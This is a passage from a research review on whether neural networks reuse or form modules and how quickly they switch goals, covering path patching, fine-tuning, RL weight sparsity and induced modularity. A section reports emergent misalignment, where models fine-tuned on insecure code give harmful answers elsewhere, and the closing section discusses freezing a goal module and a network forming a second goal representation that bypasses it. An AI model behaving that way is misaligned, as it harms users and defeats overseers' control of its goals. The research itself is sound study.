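Freezing every layer except the last is an intervention, so the result is good evidence that the network reuses those layers. But they could still be thoroughly entangled, as long as the last layer can extract the relevant information. For example, a layer that encodes two digits as their sum and difference would pass the same test, because the last layer could still recover each digit.

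Reuse also works less well when the new tasks are unfamiliar. *Meta-ticket* (2022) reports that BOIL, a method that freezes the last layer and adapts the earlier ones instead, did better than MAML when the test tasks came from a different dataset.

### Attention heads that serve two tasks

Attention heads are the parts of a language model that carry information from earlier words to later ones. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, looked for attention heads that GPT2-Medium, an older and fairly small language model, uses for two different tasks. One task is to complete a sentence that mentions two people, such as Matthew and Robert, and then says that Robert gives a ring to someone. The right answer is Matthew, the name that hasn't been repeated. The other task is to give the colour of one object from a list of three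 objects and their colours.

The experimenters traced each sub-circuit with a method called path patching. They took two inputs with different answers and ran the model on one, but replaced the output of a single head with the output it gave for the other input. They held later heads at their original values, except for the ones they wanted to study, and measured how far the model's output shifted between the two answers. They began with the heads that affect the answer directly and worked backwards.

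The two sub-circuits shared 25 heads. Four more heads mattered only for the names and three only for the colours, so the overlap was 25 out of 32, or 78 per cent. GPT2-Medium has 384 attention heads, so two random lists of the same lengths would share about two. In both tasks, some heads detect a repeated word and others, called mover heads, copy the answer. Between these steps, "inhibition" heads in the names task steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while a different group of heads in the colours task steers them towards the right object.

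GPT2-Medium answered only 49.6 per cent of the colour questions correctly, though it always named one of the three colours on the list. Merullo and colleagues found that the inhibition heads were active but spread their effect over all the colours. Another head lowers the score of whatever word it attends to. When they forced this head and the three inhibition heads to focus on the two wrong colours, accuracy rose to 93.7 per cent. The mover heads also attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the sub-circuit for names.

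This is strong evidence of a shared sub-circuit, because the researchers changed one part and correctly predicted the effect on another. The rise in accuracy is less impressive than it looks, since they had to specify for the heads which colours were wrong. They also didn't retrain the model, so the experiment doesn't show that gradient descent would find the same repair, or find it quickly.

Merullo and colleagues chose two tasks they expected to be similar, and note that overlap is hard to quantify. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) treats their result as proof that reuse can occur, but warns against assuming it in other settings. Its experiments found partial reuse between symbolic and plain-language versions of a task. But both versions ended in a yes or a no, so the shared heads might have been weighing the evidence or only producing the answer. The same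 doubt applies to the mover heads in GPT2-Medium, because both of Merullo and colleagues' tasks end by copying a word from the text.

### Fine-tuning that strengthens a sub-circuit

Fine-tuning is further training of a model that has already learned from a large body of text. Prakash, Shaham and colleagues (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, studied how it affects entity tracking. In their task, the model reads which object is in each of seven boxes and then has to name the contents of one box. They compared the language model Llama-7B with three fine-tuned versions. Vicuna was fine-tuned on conversations, and Goat and FLoat were fine-tuned on arithmetic. Fine-tuning on arithmetic also improved entity tracking.

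Using path patching, they found a sub-circuit of 72 attention heads in the original model. They then replaced the output of every other head with its average and measured how well the 72 heads did without them. They tested the same 72 heads in the fine-tuned models, with no adjustment:

| Model | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66% | 66% | 100% |
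| Vicuna | 67% | 65% | 97% |
| Goat | 82% | 73% | 89% |
| FLoat | 82% | 72% | 88% |

Random sets of the same size scored 0 or 1 per cent. The sub-circuit therefore still worked after fine-tuning and, in the two arithmetic models, became more accurate. The results were almost the same for Goat and FLoat, although Goat was trained with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which restricts the change in each weight matrix to a few independent directions, and FLoat was trained without this restriction.

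Prakash and colleagues also searched for the sub-circuit again from scratch in the arithmetic models and found 175 heads, including nearly all of the original ones. The new heads did the same jobs as the old ones, such as finding or passing on the position of the right box, or fetching the object from that position. So fine-tuning kept the method but spread it over more than twice as many heads.

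To find out where the improvement came from, the researchers copied the outputs of particular heads from a fine-tuned model into the original one while both processed the same text. Copying only the outputs of the heads that fetch the object raised Llama-7B to the accuracy of the arithmetic models. But those outputs also reflect any improvement in earlier layers, and copying the outputs of the heads that pass on the position gave a large gain too, so the result doesn't show that fine-tuning mainly changed the heads that fetch the object.

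These interventions identify the reused heads well, but they leave in place all the feedforward layers, which hold most of the model's weights. The study covers one skill, and Prakash and colleagues say that more tasks and models are needed to tell whether the result is typical. The study also compares finished models, so it doesn't measure how much training the improvement took.

### A thin layer of change

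Fine-tuning can also make a skill seem to disappear while leaving most of it intact. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to count how often a letter such as "a" occurs in a string, then fine-tuned them to count "b" instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more "b" than "a", so a network could succeed by counting "a" as before and adding one. They call such a small addition to an old skill a wrapper.

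The test for a wrapper was to search for neurons whose removal would improve performance on the old task. If fine-tuning had only added a wrapper and left the old skill intact, deleting the neurons responsible should restore the network's ability to count "a". In networks that had hardly practised counting "b" before fine-tuning, and that were fine-tuned with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons did restore that ability, while performance on the new task fell.

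This is the most direct evidence in this section that retraining can add a separable part. But the researchers built the shortcut into the data. Fine-tuning sometimes changed the underlying computation when the data lacked the shortcut or the learning rate was larger. The researchers also chose the neurons by how much deleting them helped the old task, so they may have found a way to repair the network that differs from removing what fine-tuning added.

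Jain and colleagues then trained the networks on the old task again. Networks with a lot of early training in counting "b" recovered their ability to count "a" within 100 to 1,000 iterations. Networks with little such training, which had learned wrappers, took about 3,000. A comparison network that had originally learned to count "b" took 4,500 iterations to learn to count "a", and needed a larger learning rate to do it. A small, local change therefore doesn't guarantee fast switching, since gradient descent still needed thousands of steps to undo a change that could be undone by deleting a few neurons.

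Some researchers argue that if a skill returns within a few steps, fine-tuning can't have changed it much, and they cite work by Bengio, Le Priol and their colleagues on adaptation speed. That work supports only part of the conclusion, because a network can be close to its old solution without having any modules. The evidence for a separable part comes from deleting neurons, and the fast recovery adds little to it.

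A more realistic test used small language models that write children's stories. Jain and colleagues fine-tuned six of them to stop writing plot twists, then trained them to write twists again. Some had never fully lost the skill, and one still put a twist in 69 per cent of its stories. Two others had dropped to 12 per cent, which makes them the fairest to compare with a control model that had seen no twists in its original training and also started at 12 per cent. After 30 iterations, the two models were at 56 and 44 per cent and the control was at 31. After 3,000 iterations, they were at 75 and 81 per cent and the control was at 81. The two models had apparently kept some hidden skill that helped them relearn faster at first, but the control eventually caught up.

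### Reinforcement learning and small updates

In reinforcement learning, a language model typically writes answers, a scoring rule rates them and training makes the better answers more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of published models before and after this training and found that 68.5 to 96.0 per cent were unchanged. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model imitates written answers, only 6 to 15 per cent stayed the same.

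The weights changed by reinforcement learning were scattered fairly evenly over nearly all the layers, so it does not appear to retrain one module and leave the rest alone. *AuroraRL* (2026) found the same pattern in single training steps, each of which changed about 2 per cent of the weights, spread over every weight matrix.

The updates also had nearly full rank, at more than 99 per cent of the maximum. An update can have full rank even if it changes few weights. In a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix, an update that changes only the diagonal can have full rank, though it affects just 0.1 per cent of the weights. An update formed by multiplying one column by one row has rank one, even if it changes all million weights. Neither kind of update has to follow the boundaries of a module.

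Mukherjee and colleagues repeated the training from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The resulting models did slightly better than those from the first run, with average accuracy rising from 40.3 to 41.9 per cent in one case and from 69.8 to 72.2 per cent in the other. They also compared runs with different random seeds. About 60 per cent of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37 per cent expected by chance. They took this overlap as a sign that pretrained models contain a partly consistent subnetwork for reinforcement learning.

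Later work has weakened that interpretation in two ways, one of which concerns how computers store weights. Many models use a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which keeps only two or three significant digits. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that rounding hides any change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Reinforcement learning often moves a weight by no more than about 0.000001 per step, so even if a more precise copy of the weight adds up the changes, the bfloat16 weight would change only after about 80 steps in the same direction. The paper cites an experiment by Shenfeld and colleagues in which the sparsity disappeared when training used 32-bit numbers throughout.

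Rounding may also explain some of the overlap between runs. A small weight needs only a small update to change its rounded value, so the same small weights would tend to change regardless of the random seed.

Rounding doesn't fully explain the unchanged weights. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) recounted them with a method designed for bfloat16 and still found 36 to 92 per cent unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6 to 18.8 per cent after supervised fine-tuning. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) adopts an explanation that combines rounding, small training steps and the geometry of the pretrained weights. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) reports that the proportion of unchanged weights falls as training continues, so it partly reflects how long a model has trained. The rounded models still perform well, so the changes that survive rounding must be enough to produce the new behaviour.

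### Almost any small set of weights will do

The other challenge comes from training different sets of weights, a comparison that the retraining experiment lacked. If the changed weights form a special subnetwork, training another set of the same size should work less well. In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a random 1 per cent of a model's weights, with the rest frozen. They did this with 20 random choices on mathematics and on a sorting task. Nearly all of the resulting models did at least as well as a model trained with every weight free to change, although any two of the random sets shared almost no weights.

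Training as little as 0.05 per cent of the weights gave results close to those of full training, but results collapsed at around 0.01 per cent or below. Adewuyi and colleagues think this is because only a few directions in the space of weights affect the model's behaviour much, and each direction involves a great many weights. They estimated that one model had about 44 such directions. If a model's output depends on the sum of 1,000 weights, for example, raising ten of them by 0.1 has the same effect as raising all of them by 0.001. In line with this, the best learning rate for training 1 per cent of the weights was 100 times as high as for training all of them.

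The models were small, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and training only random subsets of the weights broke down more often than ordinary training. Even so, the experiment shows why the size of an update is weak evidence about modules: a model can learn the new behaviour by changing a tiny set of weights, but almost any tiny set works. Training only the first layer or only the last layer worked less well than training a random set of the same size, whereas in Raghu and colleagues' image networks the last layer was nearly sufficient.

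The digit network tuned to a single switch is a simpler counterexample, because it changes goals with one weight but has no module for either digit. A small update shows that a nearby solution exists, but testing whether the network's parts are separable requires removing or replacing them.

A more ordinary explanation for small updates is that the new goal is close to what the model already does. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the training data mattered more than the type of training. When they fine-tuned a model to imitate its own correct answers, about 90 per cent of the weights stayed the same. When a model learned from unfamiliar data by a preference-based method that they class as reinforcement learning, only about 7 per cent of the weights stayed the same.

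Retraining also changes a model's behaviour in only a few places. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning changed a model's predictions on only a small set of tokens (words or parts of words), mostly ones to which the original model had given a low probability. Training could make so few changes quickly whether or not the model has modules.

### Broad changes after narrow training

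Narrow training can also change far more than intended. In emergent misalignment, a model fine-tuned on one narrow task starts to behave badly in many unrelated situations. For example, a model fine-tuned to write insecure code might give harmful answers to questions that have nothing to do with code. If the model had a separate module for the narrow task and fine-tuning changed only that module, the rest of its behaviour should have stayed the same.

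In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) compared models' internal activity before and after narrow fine-tuning. Activity on the training prompts and on unrelated test prompts shifted in similar directions, with moderate to high overlap. This may be because fine-tuning shifts the model's activity in much the same way whatever the prompt, as a rule input does in the multitask networks of Driscoll and colleagues. A single shift like this could be quick to learn and affect many behaviours at once.

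The damage was uneven across test questions, and the models' activity before fine-tuning helped predict which answers would get worse, so the pattern seems to depend partly on structure that was already there. Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules for one narrow task to see whether any would produce fewer side effects. They found no strong example of a model that learned the task equally well and was better aligned in general.

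These results have two possible explanations. Fine-tuning may have altered a sub-circuit that many behaviours share, or it may have disturbed a network so entangled that nothing in it can change by itself. Overlapping shifts in activity would appear in either case. A better test would be to subtract the shared shift and see whether the bad behaviour stops while the narrow skill survives. If so, the behaviour and the skill are at least partly separable, even though gradient descent changed them together.

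## Can modules be built in on purpose, and do they speed up switching?

Studying a finished network can show which parts it reuses, but not how quickly it would have switched tasks if it had been less modular. To find that out, researchers have to make some networks more modular than others and then change the goal.

### What a causal test needs

To test whether modularity causes faster switching, an experimenter can compare two groups of networks that differ in modularity but match in size, training examples seen and performance on the old goal. The experimenter then changes the goal and counts the training steps and examples each network needs to reach a set loss.

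The groups should match in size and experience, because a difference in either could explain a difference in speed. The step size should also be tuned separately for each group, because a network with larger gradients can adapt faster whatever its structure. If a penalty created the modules, it should either end before the goal changes or apply to both groups after the change. Clune and colleagues' experiment on evolved networks met some of these conditions, but not the ones about size and the penalty.

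The test should include unrelated goals as well as related ones. In the digit task, a related goal uses new values of a and b, and an unrelated goal is to report which digit has thicker strokes. Suppose the modular networks learn the related goal in 20 steps and the unrelated one in 300, while the other networks take 60 and 300. The modular networks are then faster only where their modules are useful. If the modular networks instead took 20 and 100 steps, they would be three times as fast on both goals, and a more general cause, such as larger gradients, would be more likely.

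A further control would test networks with equally separate modules that don't match the subtasks. For example, each module could receive half the pixels of each digit. If these networks switched just as fast, the benefit couldn't come from having one module per digit.

No published experiment seems to meet all these conditions, though several have achieved the first step of making a network modular without ruining its performance.

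### Inducing modules during training

The most direct method is to reward a network for keeping its weights inside clusters. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, define the clusterability of a layer as

C = (sum of squared weights inside clusters) / (sum of all squared weights)

and train the network to reduce

task loss − λC

where λ sets the strength of the reward. The experimenters divide the units into equal blocks in advance, and training moves the weight into those blocks. If the weights were spread evenly over k equal clusters, C would be 1/k.

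Ordinary networks scored close to that level even when a clustering algorithm chose the groups. An image classifier split into two clusters scored about 0.6, where an even spread would give 0.5. The small language model Pythia-70m was similar, but fine-tuning with the clusterability reward changed it dramatically:

| Clusters | Even spread | Before fine-tuning | After two epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
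| 2 | 0.500 | 0.601 | 0.983 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.240 | 0.966 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.120 | 0.946 |

Clusters can have these scores without being fully separate. With four equal clusters and a score of 0.966, a typical weight between clusters is about a ninth as large as one inside a cluster. In Béna and Goodman's networks, a few connections were enough to keep two modules' functions entangled.

The reward made sub-circuits smaller. For each class of photograph, Golechha and colleagues removed the connections that didn't contribute to recognising it. The remaining sub-circuits were on average 61 per cent larger in the ordinary network than in the clustered one. By their count, connections between clusters make up only 0.37 per cent of the network's parameters, so deleting them can't account for the difference.

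But the clusters did not become more specialised. Some clusters in the image classifier could recognise a class such as trucks almost by themselves when the other clusters were turned off, but so could some clusters in the ordinary network. In a version of the language model Gemma fine-tuned on chemistry questions, clusters hardly specialised by type of question with or without the reward, and the clustered model performed worse. The method therefore produced structural modularity without adding functional modularity. Smaller sub-circuits might leave less to change after a switch, but Golechha and colleagues did not test this by changing the goal.

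Rossigneux and Haroun (2026), in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules*, left the weights unconstrained and made groups of units compete. For each picture, only the group with the strongest activity stays on, and the network sets the others to zero. If Eₖ is the strength of group k's activity, its share is

qₖ = exp(Eₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Eⱼ/τ)

where a smaller τ gives the strongest group a larger share. Training adds a penalty proportional to

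(average entropy of the shares for each picture) − (entropy of the average shares)

Entropy is zero when one group has all the activity and highest when all groups have equal shares. With two groups and two pictures, the penalty is 0 − 0.69 = −0.69 if each picture activates a different group. It is 0 if both pictures activate the same group, or if each activates both groups equally. The penalty, which doesn't use the class labels, therefore favours networks in which each picture activates mainly one group and every group is the most active for some pictures.

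On 100 classes of ImageNet photographs, networks with four competing groups were 57.8 per cent accurate, compared with 58.8 per cent for ordinary networks. Knowing which group had won gave 0.65 units of information about the class, out of a possible 1.39. Knowing the most active group in an ordinary network gave 0.04. The competing groups tended to divide the pictures into broad categories, such as dogs and vehicles.

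Removing the groups gives a more mixed picture. Rossigneux and Haroun assigned each class to the group that won most often on its pictures, then removed one group at a time. The average falls in accuracy, in percentage points, were:

| Layer and training | Group's own classes | Other classes | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer, competition | 22.4 | 11.4 | 11.0 |
| Second layer, clusterability | 37.4 | 15.5 | 21.9 |
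| Second layer, ordinary | 32.2 | 21.6 | 10.6 |
| Third layer, competition | 27.3 | 9.2 | 18.2 |
| Third layer, clusterability | 24.5 | 10.6 | 13.9 |
| Third layer, ordinary | 19.9 | 13.1 | 6.8 |

In the second layer, competition raised the information score eighteenfold but barely changed the gap. The clusterability figures are hard to compare with the others because most of the classes in those networks belonged to a few groups. Competition clearly improved functional modularity only in the third layer.

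Competition also matters for reuse. Because only one group was active at a time during training, each group learned to do its job without the others. When every group stayed active, the groups still developed preferences for certain classes, but they worked poorly alone.

Modules that divide pictures by category might help if the new goal changed only the labels for dog breeds. They would help much less if the new goal were to name the main colour, because that involves every category. Rossigneux and Haroun tested neither kind of change.

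The modules in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* match the parts of a task more closely. The study used reinforcement learning to train small networks to reach a target on a grid, with a connection cost that depends on both weight and length. Apart from an adjustment to the length d, the cost of a connection with weight w is proportional to

log(d|w| + 1)

If d = 1, the penalty is 1.39 in total for two weights of 1 and 1.10 for a single weight of 2, so it favours one strong connection over two weaker ones. Weight decay favours the two weaker connections, because its penalty is 2 for the pair and 4 for the single weight. The training procedure also occasionally swaps the positions of units to shorten strong connections.

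As the penalty increased, the networks developed a separate module for movement along each axis of the grid. An algorithm could find these modules automatically by starting with many small clusters and merging neighbouring ones as long as this improved a combined score. The score is higher when modules keep most of their connection strength inside them and match groups of units with correlated activity.

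The researchers then altered one module at a time, without retraining. Setting every weight in one module to −50 effectively disabled it and reduced upward and downward moves by 95 per cent. When they instead reversed the signs of its weights, the network moved the wrong way, and the ratio of successes to failures on those moves went from 37:1 to 1:103.

These networks would suit a test of switching because a change such as swapping the up and down controls should require only one module to change. But the study didn't retrain them on a new goal, and its modular and ordinary networks would not make a fair comparison because they differed in size and performance. By the time modules appeared, the networks had about 90 to 97 per cent fewer parameters than ordinary ones, and their success rate had fallen by 11 to 13 per cent on the two tasks with moving obstacles.

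### Modules that designers supply

Designers can also divide a network into modules before training and let gradient descent decide what each one does. Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022), in *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, trained about 20,000 models to find out how well this works. One of their tasks resembles the digit task with a cue. The network receives two numbers and a rule c, and has to output

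y = α_c x₁ + β_c x₂

They compared four designs of similar size:

- A monolithic network has no separate modules.
- A modular network has one module per rule, and each module learns both an answer and a gate for that answer.
- A third design is the same, except that the gates depend only on the rule.
- In the last design, the experimenters set the gates so that each rule always uses its own module.

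The last design usually performed best and also learned faster. Its advantage was greatest when there were many rules. With only a few, monolithic networks often did about as well. When gradient descent had to learn the gates, the modular networks beat the monolithic ones, but often only slightly.

The learned gates tended to leave some modules nearly unused while others handled several rules, a problem called collapse. Mittal and colleagues measured it partly by

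1 − R × (share of the least used module)

where R is the number of modules. If the least used of four modules handles 5 per cent of the work, the score is 0.8, compared with 0 if all four do equal amounts. Collapse became worse as the number of rules grew, and letting the gates depend only on the rule reduced it only slightly. Sandbrink and colleagues got modules to specialise with fast gates and long blocks of one task, whereas these networks saw all the rules mixed together.

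The faster learning supports the idea that well-matched modules help, but it doesn't show how quickly a trained network can switch tasks, because the networks learned every rule from scratch and the rules didn't change afterwards. Mittal and colleagues left fine-tuning on new rules for later work.

Modules may learn faster partly because they need fewer examples. A lookup table for two digits needs 100 entries, and one for six digits needs a million. Six separate recognisers, each with ten entries, need only 60. Boopathy, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Neural Network Scaling Laws with Modularity*, develop a theory along these lines for tasks of the form

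y(x) = (1/√k) Σⱼ yⱼ(Uⱼᵀx)

Here each of k functions yⱼ depends on only a few combinations of the inputs, which the matrix Uⱼ selects. In this model, the number of examples an ordinary network needs grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, but the number needed by a modular network with the same form as the task doesn't depend on the input dimension.

The theory assumes that networks are linear in their parameters and that the parts of a task add up. The modules also have to find the right combinations of inputs. Boopathy and colleagues did not expect the architecture alone to ensure this, so they added a learning rule that aligns the modules with the task. The rule improved results on sums of sine waves and on a compositional version of the CIFAR-10 photographs. They measured how many examples a network needs to learn a task for the first time. A network that had already found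 the right combinations should need fewer examples to switch to a new goal that uses them, but they didn't test this.

Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Growth of Hierarchical Networks*, come closer to measuring how quickly networks switch tasks. Their networks read a stream of 1s and 0s and report whether the last N digits contain an odd number of 1s. Once a network solves the task for one value of N, it moves on to N + 1. The modular network then gains a new module, which starts as a copy of the previous module and receives signals from it. Training changes only the new module. The non-modular network has a single recurrent core, and training changes all of it and continues to include the earlier tasks. The researchers sized the networks so that both kinds had similar numbers of trainable parameters at N = 30.

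All but the smallest modular networks solved a new task after every epoch of training, and one reached N = 200. The non-modular networks improved more and more slowly and then stopped. But the architecture suits this sequence of goals unusually well. Each new module receives the previous module's activity from one time step earlier, which already contains the answer for the N digits before the current one. To get the answer for the last N + 1 digits, the new module only has to combine that answer with the current digit.

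In another test, Hamidi and colleagues trained both kinds of network up to N = 10 and then gave them ten epochs to learn a harder version. The modular networks reached higher accuracy, although both kinds did worse as N increased. The test compared accuracy after a fixed amount of training, whereas switching cost is the amount of training needed to reach a given accuracy. It is still the closest to a switching test among these studies of modular architectures, but it included no unrelated goals, and the two kinds of network differed in training procedure as well as modularity.

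Some researchers test whether a network can handle new combinations of familiar parts without retraining, an ability called compositional generalisation. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization*, introduce an index of how consistently a network's internal activity responds when one part of the input changes. They estimate it by replacing the network's activity on one input with its activity on another. They prove that if the index is at least M on the training data, the extra error on new combinations is at most a constant times 1 − M, plus statistical terms.

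Across four kinds of transformer and two language tests, including the SCAN command task, the index had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy on new combinations. The index predicts accuracy well, but the architectures could differ in other ways that affect accuracy. It may also measure something close to the ability it predicts, since a network that processes "twice" consistently internally is likely to handle "jump twice" correctly.

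*Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers* (2026) warns that many positive results for models that answer directly may be artefacts of benchmark design. For example, "add 2, then add 3" and "add 3, then add 2" are different sequences of steps but the same function, so a network that has practised one has nothing new to learn for the other. Even without this flaw, a test without retraining can't show how quickly a network would learn a goal it initially fails.

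### Could an agent's goal sit in one module?

If modules could be replaced separately, the most useful one to replace might be the one that represents an agent's goal. In 2022 the AI Safety Camp team sketched a way to encourage an agent to develop such a module. They would train the agent in a small two-dimensional world and keep changing its objective, but every objective would require the same navigation skills. With connection costs added to further encourage modularity, the agent might develop one module for navigation and another where objectives could be swapped in and out. The team also considered keeping the goal fixed and varying the skills needed to reach it.

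The team then imagined using this for AI safety. Developers would find the goal module in a fairly weak system, freeze its weights once the goal was acceptable, and train the rest of the system to become far more capable. The team highly doubted that this would work and told it as a story about why such research matters. They also called the idea of a goal module vague and possibly not feasible.

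Freezing a goal module might not preserve the goal. In the digit task, if the final weight a is frozen at 1, gradient descent can still make the left recogniser output three times the digit, which has the same effect on the answer as raising a to 3. A network could also develop a second representation of the goal elsewhere and stop using the frozen one. The team recognised this second problem and said later training would have to make the old module always preferable to a new one, but they did not know how to do that.

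*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) provides evidence about where a trained agent represents its goal. They studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner region. When it was somewhere else, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes headed for the corner. Three distances in the maze predicted its choice with 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 71 per cent for always guessing the cheese.

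Mini and colleagues found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network tracked the position of the cheese. Each channel is a 16 by 16 grid of activations that roughly corresponds to a map of the maze, so the layer has 32,768 activations. Raising a single activation in one of the 11 channels often sent the network to the matching place in the maze, even when the cheese was elsewhere.

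The control was only partial, and some squares were hard to reach, especially those far from the route to the top right corner. The researchers measured success by averaging the probability of each step on the direct path to a chosen square. Across small mazes with no cheese, the score was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At 0.695 per step, the chance of following a ten-step path without a detour is under 3 per cent. Moving the actual cheese worked better than either edit, so other parts of the network must also have tracked it.

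This falls short of a replaceable goal module. The information was spread over several channels, and editing all the known ones left other routes intact. The edit also seems to have changed the cheese location the network used, not whether it headed for the cheese or the corner. The edit required no training, but the experimenters had to find the channels and change them by hand, so it doesn't show that gradient descent would redirect the network in the same way.

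The grid networks with a connection cost suggest that a goal affecting every kind of movement may work better as a signal sent to many modules than as a module of its own. In one task there were two keys, and an input specified which one to reach. Even at the highest connection cost, the modules for both axes still used that input, because the correct movement along each axis depended on the target's location. Changing the signal would redirect the agent without retraining, but only among goals its modules had already learned to follow.
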